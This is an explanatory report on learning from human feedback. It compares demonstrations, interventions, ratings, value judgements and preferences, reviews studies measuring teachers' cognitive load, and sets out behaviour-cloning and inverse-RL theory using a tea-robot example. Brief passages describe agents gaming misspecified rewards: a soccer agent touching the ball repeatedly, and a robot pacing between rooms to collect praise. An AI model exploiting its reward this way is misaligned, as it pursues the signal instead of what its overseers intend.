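# Human feedback as a training signal: which forms suit policies, reward functions and value functions, and what they demand of the teacher

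## What a person can tell a learning machine, and what the machine can learn

Reinforcement learning methods train a machine to find, by trial and error, the actions that bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each step. They work well when somebody can define the reward in advance, such as the score in a video game or a win in a board game, but nobody has a formula for a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in many real problems defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. Rough substitutes can encourage the wrong behavior. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball, and that might therefore learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

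Learning from human feedback replaces or supplements the written reward with input from a person, the teacher. The teacher can perform the task, take over when the machine errs, score what it did, estimate how things will turn out, or choose between two behaviours. Each of these forms of input is a signal. The machine uses the signals to fit a learning target, which is a policy, a reward function or a value function. The choice between two outputs is so dominant in the fine-tuning of language models that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only that. The 141 papers that Metz and colleagues surveyed cover many other signals, including facial expressions and physical pushes on a robot's arm.

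### States, trajectories and return

A state is the information the machine has about its surroundings when it acts. For a robot, that might be a camera image and its joint angles; for a language model, it is the text so far. An action leads to a reward and a new state. A trajectory is a sequence of states with the actions taken in them, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and the sum running until the task ends,

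$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task could go on forever, and it makes reaching a reward sooner worth more. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. We can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the task continues for another step. When the length of the task is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can be 1, which means no discounting.

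This report uses one small example from here on. A robot in a kitchen has to bring a full cup of tea to a table. It can go straight over a rug, which takes one move and delivers a half-spilled cup for a reward of 4. Or it can go round in three moves: into the hall (−1), to the door (−1), and to the table with a full cup (+10). Delivery ends the task, and there is no discounting because the −1s already penalize delay. The return is 4 over the rug and −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 the long way round, so the robot should go round.

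The choice of $\gamma$ can change which route is better. With discounting, the long way is worth $-1 - \gamma + 10\gamma^2$, which drops below the rug's value of 4 when $\gamma$ is under about 0.76. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the long way is worth −1 and the rug is worth 4.

### Policy, reward function, value function

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward function $R(s, a)$ gives a number for a single step. A value function gives the return to expect, and it comes in two forms:

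$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when the machine acts by policy $\pi$. So $V$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q$ is the expected return from taking one particular action there and following $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average:

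$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

For the tea robot, these are easiest to work out backwards from the end. Under the policy that goes round the rug, one move remains at the door and it earns 10, so V(door) = 10. Moving from the hall to the door earns −1, so V(hall) = −1 + 10 = 9. Moving from the start to the hall also earns −1, so V(start) = −1 + 9 = 8. Going over the rug earns 4 and ends the task, so Q(start, rug) = 4. At the start, the advantage of the rug is therefore 4 − 8 = −4, and the advantage of the hall is 8 − 8 = 0.

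The best available action has an advantage of zero here because advantages, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, always average to zero, and this robot goes round every time. A robot that always starts over the rug, but would finish properly if someone set it down in the hall, has a V(start) of 4, so for it the advantage of the hall is 8 − 4 = +4.

| First move | Into the hall | Over the rug |
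|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 4 |
| Advantage, for a robot that goes round | 0 | −4 |
| Advantage, for a robot that takes the rug | +4 | 0 |

Rewards depend only on the task, but values and advantages also depend on how the machine currently behaves, so they change as it learns.

A robot can act on a policy immediately. Sutton and Barto, in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, call the policy the core of an agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. But a policy doesn't record why an action was right. Suppose somebody rolls up the rug, so that the straight route now delivers a full cup in one move and is worth 10. A robot following the old policy still goes round and collects 8. V(start) = 8 remains correct for that robot, but the old value of the straight route, Q(start, rug) = 4, is now wrong.

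A reward function still applies in the new room if it describes results, such as 10 for a full cup on the table, 4 for a half-spilled one and −1 for a move that delivers nothing. Optimising it again there produces the straight route. This is the usual argument for learning rewards, though Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, describe it only as a belief among researchers that a reward function is a more robust and transferable definition of the task than a policy. However, the machine has to solve the task afresh, by planning or by more trial and error, and behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. Someone who watches the robot take the detour could infer that a full cup is worth 10, or 100, or that the rug is off limits. All three explain the route equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour once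 the furniture moves.

A value function lets the machine learn before the task is over. In November 2025, the researcher Ilya Sutskever gave Patel an example from chess (*Ilya Sutskever*). A player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Without a value function, a machine that takes many thousands of steps to produce a solution learns nothing until somebody grades the result. After one move, the tea robot has collected a reward of only −1, but V(hall) = 9 already shows that it is on course.

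How much this helps in practice is less settled. Sutskever said in the same conversation that value functions did not then play a very prominent role. Patel objected that the space of possible attempts may be too wide for a machine to learn the value of a half-finished one. Sutskever expected this difficulty to be overcome, but also thought that a machine could reach the same result without a value function, just more slowly.

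To choose an action using V, the machine must also be able to predict where each action leads. With Q, it can pick the action with the highest Q value without making those predictions.

### Five signals

| Signal | What the teacher does | With the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or writes the answer, for the machine to learn from | Steers the robot round by the hall |
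| Intervention | Watches the machine act, and takes over or stops it when needed | Seizes the controls as the robot heads for the rug |
| Rating | Gives a score, praise or blame to one action, segment or trajectory | Gives the half-spilled delivery 2 out of 5 |
| Value judgement | Estimates how good the long-run outcome of a state or action is | Puts the robot's prospects in the hall at 9 |
| Preference | Says which of two behaviours is better | Picks the long way over the rug |

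The teacher may end up driving in both demonstration and intervention, but Waytowich and colleagues distinguish them by who has control. A demonstrator has full control throughout, an intervening teacher shares it with the machine, and a teacher who only evaluates leaves it to the machine. In practice, demonstrations and interventions provide data on different states. A careful demonstrator never drives onto the rug, so the recording doesn't show what to do halfway across it. An intervention starts wherever the machine has got into trouble.

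Unlike a demonstration, an intervention also shows that the teacher judged the machine's own course bad enough to stop. A teacher who only blocks a move, without supplying another, conveys that judgement but gives the machine no action to copy. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, class a block as strong negative feedback. If the teacher replaces the machine's action or trajectory with a better one, the replacement is a correction. Metz and colleagues note that when a teacher is free to step in and does not, the machine may be able to take this as agreement.

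A rating and a value judgement can both be a single number, but a rating grades behaviour the teacher has seen, while a value judgement is a forecast. If the robot clips the door frame but keeps all the tea in the cup, the teacher should rate that move poorly and still judge the robot's prospects excellent. The forecast also depends on an assumption about who acts next. The 9 in the hall is right if the robot will carry on to the door, but a teacher who expects it to wander off should give a lower figure.

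A value judgement also differs from a rating in its units, because it estimates return, whereas a rating uses the teacher's own scale. The two correspond only loosely. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories from simulated control tasks and frequently gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Even so, training on their ratings worked only slightly less well than training on simulated ones. A critique is a rating that marks which part of a trajectory was good or bad instead of scoring the whole.

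A teacher doesn't need a scale to express a preference. A teacher who chooses the long way rather than the rug ranks 8 above 4 without having to produce either number.

### Why praise is not reward

The word "reward" has three meanings in this field. It can mean the reward function the teacher has in mind, which represents what the teacher cares about; the reward the teacher gives, such as a click on a "good" button; or the reward model, which is the machine's estimate of the teacher's reward function. Metz and colleagues distinguish the estimate from the true function, and add that a true function may not exist where the judgement rests on taste.

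*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a person's evaluative advice from an ordinary reward function by its source, which is an observer rather than the environment. The tea robot example shows that the content can differ too. The right first step, into the hall, has an immediate reward of −1, while the wrong one has an immediate reward of 4. Any sensible teacher would praise the step into the hall and scold the robot for choosing the rug, reversing the order of the rewards. This kind of praise follows Q or the advantage, or just means "correct", so a machine that treats it as reward is interpreting it incorrectly.

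Under this misreading, suppose each entry into the hall earns +1 of praise and the robot can step back into the kitchen without penalty. Without discounting, pacing between the two rooms then earns more than any delivery could. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier work in which they often appeared. They argue that feedback is better read as a comment on the machine's behaviour. The comment can also depend on what the teacher has come to expect. When they asked people to train a virtual dog, the same step tended to draw praise if the dog had behaved badly before and blame if it had behaved well. Similarly, in the last two rows of the first table, the same move scores +4 for one robot and 0 for another.

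So one click on "good" can mean at least four things. Zhang and colleagues sort existing algorithms by whether they treat it as a label for the right action, a reward, a value or an advantage. They report that in tests with artificial feedback, an algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind it assumed.

### What makes a signal fit a target

A form of feedback therefore suits a learning target if it carries the information the target needs and people can give it accurately without too much effort.

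The information a demonstration provides depends on what the machine is learning. One demonstration of the long way gives a policy all three of its actions. For a reward function, it implies only that going round is at least as good as crossing the rug, which is roughly what a single preference would show. Demonstrations and preferences differ more in larger tasks. A demonstration ranks the route taken against other routes from the same starting point, while a teacher can compare any two trajectories, such as one that brings a full cup from the far end of the house and one that brings a half-spilled cup from the kitchen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore leave less uncertainty about the reward function than demonstrations do. However, the proof allows for comparisons across the whole space of trajectories,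 which no real teacher has time to make.

The accuracy of feedback depends on what the teacher can do. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. In one experiment described in the 2019 survey, a machine trained on people's evaluations outperformed those same people at the task. But when a simulated body has many joints and no human shape, it is hard to judge whether one movement at one instant was good, and easier to say which of two short clips looks better. Experts also cannot always supply the right action. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot hands and arms, points out that where correction is impossible, an expert can at least mark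 bad data for removal.

Giving feedback takes time, money and mental effort, which researchers gauge with questionnaires and response times. Value judgements are useful to a learning machine but hard for people to give. Sutton and Barto stress that values are much harder to determine than rewards, because they have to be estimated over a long run of experience. A teacher who looked at the robot in the hall and said "9" would give a value function the number it needs, but most people would offer only a vague judgement such as "so far, so good".

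## How the mental load of teaching is measured

To predict how well the tea robot will do from the hall, a teacher has to keep in mind how full the cup is, which way the robot is facing and what it usually does next. Cognitive load is the share of working memory that a task like this occupies. The concept comes from cognitive load theory, which educational researchers developed to improve teaching. The theory's central premise, according to *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), is that working memory holds only about seven new items at once, but people retrieve familiar material from long-term memory in chunks that take up much less room.

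The theory divides load into intrinsic load, which comes from the task, and extraneous load, which comes from how the task is presented. Comparing videos of two routes to the table has some intrinsic load on any screen. If the software shows the videos on separate pages, the teacher also has to remember the first while looking for the second, which adds extraneous load. A better interface can remove extraneous load, so a signal may look demanding in an experiment only because the interface was poor.

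### Load, effort, skill, fatigue and data quality

Giving a signal can take a lot of time or physical work but little mental effort, as when somebody pushes a heavy robot arm through a simple movement. Mental load can also fall while the time stays the same. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people who labelled conversations with a purpose-built tool reported significantly lower load, but the tool had no noticeable effect on how long they took.

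Fatigue builds up over a session even when each judgement is easy. The labellers in that study began to show signs of it after an hour. Load and fatigue are hard to separate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare clips by how far each fell short of the best possible behaviour. The training did not influence the choices of people who also had to learn a second, unfamiliar task. The researchers suspect the extra learning overloaded and tired them.

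Skill is what the teacher must be able to do before starting. A practised driver can steer the tea robot through the hall almost without thinking, while a beginner has to work out each push of the joystick. The same demonstration therefore puts a different mental load on each of them, so we can infer little about the load on beginners from a low average among experts.

Low load does not guarantee good data either. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot moved around them. The participants rated how well it kept its distance with a thumbs up or down. Software prompted 21 of them after every third crate, and the other 23 opened the feedback window whenever they liked. The prompted group gave more feedback, about nine responses each compared with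 five, with no credible difference in reported load. But 93% of their responses were positive, compared with 78% in the other group, and their ratings were much less accurate at predicting how safe they later said they had felt. One possible reason is that the prompt appeared just after a successful delivery.

### The instruments

Nobody can observe working memory directly, so researchers infer load from behaviour or ask people about it.

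One method gives the teacher a second, simple task while teaching, such as pressing a key whenever a light changes colour. If teaching takes up most of the teacher's working memory, less is left for the light, and the teacher presses the key later. The test runs throughout the session and does not depend on teachers judging their own load accurately. However, the second task adds to the load, and Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, point out that it may add less for people with a large working memory.

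The choice of second job strongly affects what is measured. *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations* (Esmaeili Bijarsari, 2021) found that researchers typically devise their own for each study, which makes results hard to compare. The two jobs can also interfere because they need the same sense or the same hands. A teacher who steers by keyboard may respond late to the light only because their fingers are busy. A very easy second job may not detect load at all. *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners* describes earlier work in which pressing a button for a red rectangle showed little or no change in listening effort, while a task about the meaning of words was more sensitive.

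The Paas scale, which the psychologist Fred Paas published in 1992, is a single question about how much mental effort a task demanded, with nine possible answers. Answering takes seconds and does not interrupt the task. But the teacher has to rate a whole session from memory with one number, which doesn't show whether the effort came from a hard judgement or a badly designed screen. People may also misjudge their own load, or understate it to look competent.

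NASA-TLX, short for the NASA Task Load Index, asks about six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *An examination of the interrelationships among NASA-TLX dimensions utilizing the DEMATEL method* sets out the full procedure. The respondent rates each item from 0 to 100, then goes through all 15 possible pairs of items and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. With $x_i$ for the rating of item $i$ and $n_i$ for the number of times the respondent picked it,

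$$\text{workload} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{n_i}{15}\, x_i$$

Many researchers now skip the pairs and use the plain average, known as the raw score. This is convenient, but it can hide the quantity of interest here. Suppose that one teacher steers the tea robot with a stiff joystick and another marks the best part of a video:

| Item (0 to 100) | Steering | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 20 | 70 |
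| Physical demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 25 |
| Performance (100 is poor) | 20 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 40 |
| Raw score | 40 | 40 |

Both teachers score 40, although the second found the work far more mentally demanding.

Researchers also alter the questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares three ways of demonstrating, leaves out time pressure and uses a scale of 1 to 7. A score means little without another to compare it with, as *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* acknowledges. The eight people who rated trajectories in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7. They tried no other signal, so this low score cannot show that ratings are less work than other signals.

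Response time is easy to record and doesn't rely on self-report. Darejeh and colleagues warn that experience, motivation and tiredness all affect it, and that a slow answer can come from boredom as well as overload. In teaching, response time also depends on the form of feedback. A teacher who watches two ten-second clips in turn needs at least twenty seconds to state a preference, however obvious the answer.

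Confidence measures how sure teachers are of their own answers. It can reveal that a question was confusing, but it doesn't measure mental load or accuracy. For example, a teacher might confidently drive the tea robot over the rug, which is a bad demonstration.

### Four forms of teaching on the same people

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) compared four forms of teaching using all of these instruments, though only the frustration question from NASA-TLX. They recruited 150 online workers and analysed data from the 144 who completed the study properly. Half worked on a lunar-lander game and half on image captions. Each person used all four forms, answering five questions with each after some practice, and the researchers balanced their order across participants.

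In the lander game, a craft has to land upright between two flags. Participants demonstrated by flying it with four keys. For the other forms of feedback, they watched recorded flights, half of which were failures. They gave one flight a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two flights, or used a slider to select the best part of a flight. In the image task, participants demonstrated by typing a caption. They could also give a suggested caption a thumbs up or down, choose between two captions, or select the parts of the picture that best justified a caption.

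While they did this, participants pressed a key each time a coloured circle turned pink. They rated their confidence after every answer. After using each form of feedback, they answered the Paas question and four more, about frustration, needless complexity, ease of use and overall confidence. At the end, they ranked the forms. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except those in the ranking.

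| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the pink circle | Slower during demonstrations than thumbs | Fastest during marking |
| Reported mental effort | Highest for marking; higher for preferences than thumbs | Highest for marking |
| Time to answer | Longest for marking; longer for preferences than demonstrations or thumbs | Longest for marking |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrations and thumbs than for preferences and marking | Highest for demonstrations, then thumbs, then the other two |
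| Frustration, complexity, ease of use | Marking worst on all three | Marking worst on all three; preferences more needlessly complex than thumbs |
| Overall confidence with the form | Lowest for marking | Lowest for marking; higher for demonstrations than preferences |
| Participants' ranking, best first | Demonstrations, preferences, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, preferences, demonstrations, marking |

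Marking the best part did badly on everything except the pink circle. The paper calls this form "Evaluating", although researchers usually use "evaluative feedback" to mean praise, blame or scores. Koppol and colleagues class thumbs up and down as "Categorizing", and thumbs, the simplest kind of rating, were among the easiest forms. Their finding that Evaluating puts the most mental load on people is therefore about critiques, and doesn't show that ratings are hard to give. The paper also classes corrections as Evaluating, but no participant made one.

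Demonstrations did not fit the researchers' expectation that load would rise with the number of possible responses. With four keys and ten time steps, there are $4^{10}$, about a million, ways to fly the lander. A slider that selects one unbroken stretch of the same ten steps offers only 55 choices, yet people found it much harder. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people flying the lander take mental shortcuts and never consider most of the possible flights. The number of responses doesn't explain the result for preferences either. A preference and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating each have two possible answers, but the lander participants found preferences harder, perhaps because they had to watch and remember two flights.

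The measures conflict most in the image task. Participants said that marking took the most mental effort, and they spent longest on it, but they reacted fastest to the circle while doing it. In the secondary task, faster reactions indicate a lower mental load, so by that measure marking was the lightest of the four forms. Koppol and colleagues suggest that questions that took longer gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. People may also have reported annoyance as mental effort, since they found marking the most frustrating and needlessly complex form.

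The lander results also conflict, though less. Koppol and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and thumbs put the least mental load on the teacher, which fits what participants reported and how long they took. But participants reacted more slowly to the circle when demonstrating than when giving thumbs. Flying may have used more working memory, or participants may have been slower only because their fingers were on other keys. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

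### Is judging easier than showing?

Researchers had assumed for years that giving feedback was easier than demonstrating. Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011), for example, wrote in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that feedback "likely places a lower cognitive load on teachers than demonstrating". They also expected it to require less skill, much as a coach need not perform as well as the athlete. The same two buttons can be used to give feedback on any task, whereas a demonstrator needs controls for each machine.

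Their pilot study compared what machines learned from the two signals but did not measure load. Sixteen students in a first-semester computing course taught a simulated cart to balance a pole, and 13 of them also finished teaching an underpowered car to climb a hill. Each student taught once by demonstrating and once by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. From the demonstrations, the machine learned to imitate the student's actions in similar states. From the feedback, it learned to predict how the student would respond to each action, and chose the action with the best predicted response.

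Knox and colleagues found that demonstrations worked better than feedback in both tasks, during teaching and in the machine's final policy. But the groups were small, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also assigned the order by a simulated coin toss, and 14 of the 16 students ended up giving feedback first in the pole task. When they compared only the sessions in which each signal came second, the gap almost disappeared. Partway through the study, they began telling students to give feedback often. After that, the machines learned better from feedback and, for no obvious reason, from demonstrations too.

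Contrary to their own expectation about skill, Knox and colleagues concluded that people need more preparation to give feedback than to demonstrate, and that before judging an unfamiliar task they should be able to do it themselves or see somebody do it well. Controlling the cart taught students how the task worked, and the controls resembled a video game. The feedback buttons were simple but strange to them.

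A later study, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, also found that people taught less accurately when they judged a machine's actions. One group told the machine which action to take, and another judged the actions it had chosen. The group that recommended actions was about twice as accurate and kept helping for more than twice as many steps. Recommending an action, like demonstrating a whole task, requires the teacher to supply the answer.

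Thumbs, preferences and critiques are all judgements, but the 2021 results support the old assumption that judging is easier than demonstrating for, at most, the simplest of them. Thumbs may be a little less demanding than demonstrations. In the lander game, people reacted faster to the circle when giving thumbs than when demonstrating, but did not report significantly less mental effort. Preferences were no less demanding than demonstrations on any measure in that game, and they took longer. Critiques, which involved marking the best part, were harder than demonstrations on every self-report in both tasks.

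### How far the 2021 results reach

Koppol and colleagues deliberately chose the easiest version of each form. Flying with four keys is much easier than guiding a robot arm with many joints, which Knox and colleagues thought might be too complex for a teacher to control. Giving a thumbs up or down is easier than giving a score out of ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, but the 2021 study did not test this because nobody in it used a rating scale.

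The recorded flights may also have made judging easier than usual. The researchers made them by hand, with as many failures as successes, while a real learner produces long runs of similar attempts. But the failures may have been awkward to mark, since participants had to find the best part of a bad flight. Five questions per form are also too few to show what happens when someone gives hundreds of answers.

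The study trained no machine and did not check whether the answers were good, so the extra work of a critique might be worthwhile. *Tell me why* (2024) accepts that marking the better and worse parts of trajectories takes more thought than giving a plain preference, but argues that machines then learn faster and need less teaching overall. A simulated teacher supplied all the markings in its experiments, so they showed a learning gain but did not measure the effort real teachers would need to make.

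Cui, Koppol and colleagues published a survey, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), in the same year as their experiment. They wrote that nobody had directly studied how differences in load between signals affect what a machine learns, that self-reported load varies greatly from person to person, and that the field had no common measure of what teaching demands of the teacher.

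Evidence has accumulated slowly since. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025 that reported effects on both the robot and its teachers, and only five had measured cognitive load. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), participants could use all three signals named in the title, but they compared learning methods rather than signals. For language models, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) finds little direct evidence on whether strain affects how people rank answers.

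A later experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), measured both load and learning with the same teachers. Eleven people defended a simulated airport by directing five drones against an intruder. In the first round they controlled all the drones themselves. In the second they watched a trained agent fly them and stepped in to correct it. After each round of 30 to 40 episodes, they filled in NASA-TLX.

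Participants reported significantly lower mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting than when giving full demonstrations, but physical demand did not differ significantly. New agents trained on 500 corrected episodes exceeded an 80% success rate within about 1,000 training episodes and did significantly better than agents trained on 500 full demonstrations.

However, all participants demonstrated first, so they had already practised with the drones and the interface when they began correcting. The agent they corrected could also win most games by itself, whereas people demonstrating in the same scenario won only 64% on average. Much of the reduction in mental load may have come from working with a competent agent, which a teacher correcting a beginner would not have.

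## Demonstrations

A demonstration records the states the teacher passed through and the action they took in each. A policy maps states to actions, so it can be trained directly on these pairs. Learning a reward or value function from the same recording takes extra assumptions or data, because the recording contains no scores.

### Copying the teacher's actions

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the machine learns to predict the teacher's action from the state. It needs no reward or trial and error. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that learned to follow a forest trail this way. A hiker wore cameras, and the training data paired each image with the direction the hiker walked.

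With $D$ for the set of recorded state-action pairs, the machine looks for the policy that minimises

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This loss is zero if the policy gives a probability of 1 to every action the teacher took, and it grows as those probabilities fall. One demonstration of the tea robot's long route supplies three pairs. A policy that gives each of the teacher's moves a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.32. If the policy instead gives the hall only 0.5 at the start, the loss rises to 0.90.

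Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for a language model. The teacher writes an answer to a prompt, and the model learns to predict that answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Both losses penalise any departure from the teacher's choice, whether or not it matters. A harmless synonym can raise a language model's loss as much as a wrong date. The machine also copies the teacher's mistakes. If half the recorded routes cross the rug, the best-fitting policy crosses it half the time.

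### How small errors grow

During training, the machine makes predictions only from states the teacher reached. When it acts alone, its own earlier actions determine which states it reaches. A tea robot that drifts onto the rug has no demonstration to copy there and may make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the machine departs from the teacher's action at step $t$ when it is in a state the teacher would have reached, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. The machine's first departure comes at step $t$ with a probability of at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case it never recovers, so that step and all the later ones go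 wrong, which makes $T - t + 1$ steps. Therefore

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t = T^2 \epsilon$$

For an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, the cost of getting every step wrong. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected cost would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

A machine can reach this worst case if it always gets the first move wrong but would copy the teacher perfectly from any later state in the recordings. It makes one error in 100 when tested on the teacher's states, yet spends all 100 steps off course when it acts alone. If the errors are spread out instead, with a 1% chance of going off course at each step and no recovery, about 37 steps go wrong on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell,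 2010) also gives the formula for a sequence-prediction problem in which a second error can cancel the first, which yields about 29 mistakes for the same numbers.

Mistakes do much less harm if they are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues proved that if one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the teacher takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$, this bound is 3 instead of 100. However, $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the machine visits, which the teacher's recordings don't cover. To reduce it directly, the teacher has to label those states, which is a form of correction.

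### When the penalty shrinks

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that behaviour cloning's quadratic growth in error is the best possible in the worst case, even if the machine can query the teacher during training. But that worst case involves a machine that may need a separate rule for every time step, whereas most modern systems use one network throughout.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives a better guarantee for such systems from the same log loss. It bounds the chance that the machine departs from the teacher anywhere in a trajectory, instead of adding up errors step by step. The number of demonstrations the machine needs then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as in a task that either succeeds or fails, the number need not grow with $T$ at all. The proof assumes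 that the network can represent the teacher's policy exactly and that the teacher always does the same thing in the same state. Quadratic growth can return if the teacher acts partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks. Length also made little difference to text generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

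Robots face an additional difficulty because their actions are continuous, so a robot arm cannot match the teacher's movement exactly, as a language model can match a token. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the machine's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away. The demonstrations in these problems fit two different physical systems, so they don't show which one the machine is in, and copying the teacher's corrections for one system destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a problem, applying no control eventually did better than every cloned policy.

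The exponential result for stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed kind of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew more slowly with action chunking, in which the machine predicts several actions from one observation and does them all before looking again. They also proved that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that variety matters because a good fit to the recordings guarantees that the policy matches the teacher only near the teacher's own path. A tea robot therefore benefits from a teacher who sometimes wobbles off that path and steers back.

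Human teachers also complicate the theory because their actions don't depend only on the current state. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They could predict a person's action better from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from a delayed observation succeeded at least as often as one that used chunks of actions. Some of the benefit of chunking seems to come from modelling human delays, although they also found that chunking reduced compounding errors and made policies more robust.

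### Inferring what the teacher wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the teacher's behaviour. In a typical method, the machine starts with a random policy and looks for a reward function that scores the teacher's behaviour above its own. It then retrains on that reward function and repeats both steps until it behaves like the teacher. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, since each round involves solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. However, because the machine practises in states it reaches itself, the resulting policy is less vulnerable to compounding errors than a cloned one.

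Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns the same reward. More demonstrations do not resolve this ambiguity, since the reward remains uncertain even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

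Suppose the tea robot knows that each move without a delivery costs 1, but not that a full cup is worth 10 and a half-spilled one 4. Call these unknown values $f$ and $h$. The long route is worth $f - 2$ and the rug is worth $h$, so a teacher who goes round reveals only that

$$f - 2 \ge h$$

This holds whether a full cup is worth 10 or 100. Suppose building work makes the detour five moves longer. With $f = 10$ and $h = 4$, going round is worth only 3, so the robot should cross the rug, but with $f = 100$ it is worth 93 and the robot should still go round.

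Watching the teacher in the altered house would help. If the teacher now crosses the rug, then $f - 7 \le h$, and for $h = 4$ the value of a full cup must lie between 6 and 11. But if the robot did not already know the penalty for a move, a reward of zero everywhere would explain both demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that no algorithm can be sure of recognising this case, because an indifferent teacher may do anything, including exactly what a teacher with strong preferences would do.

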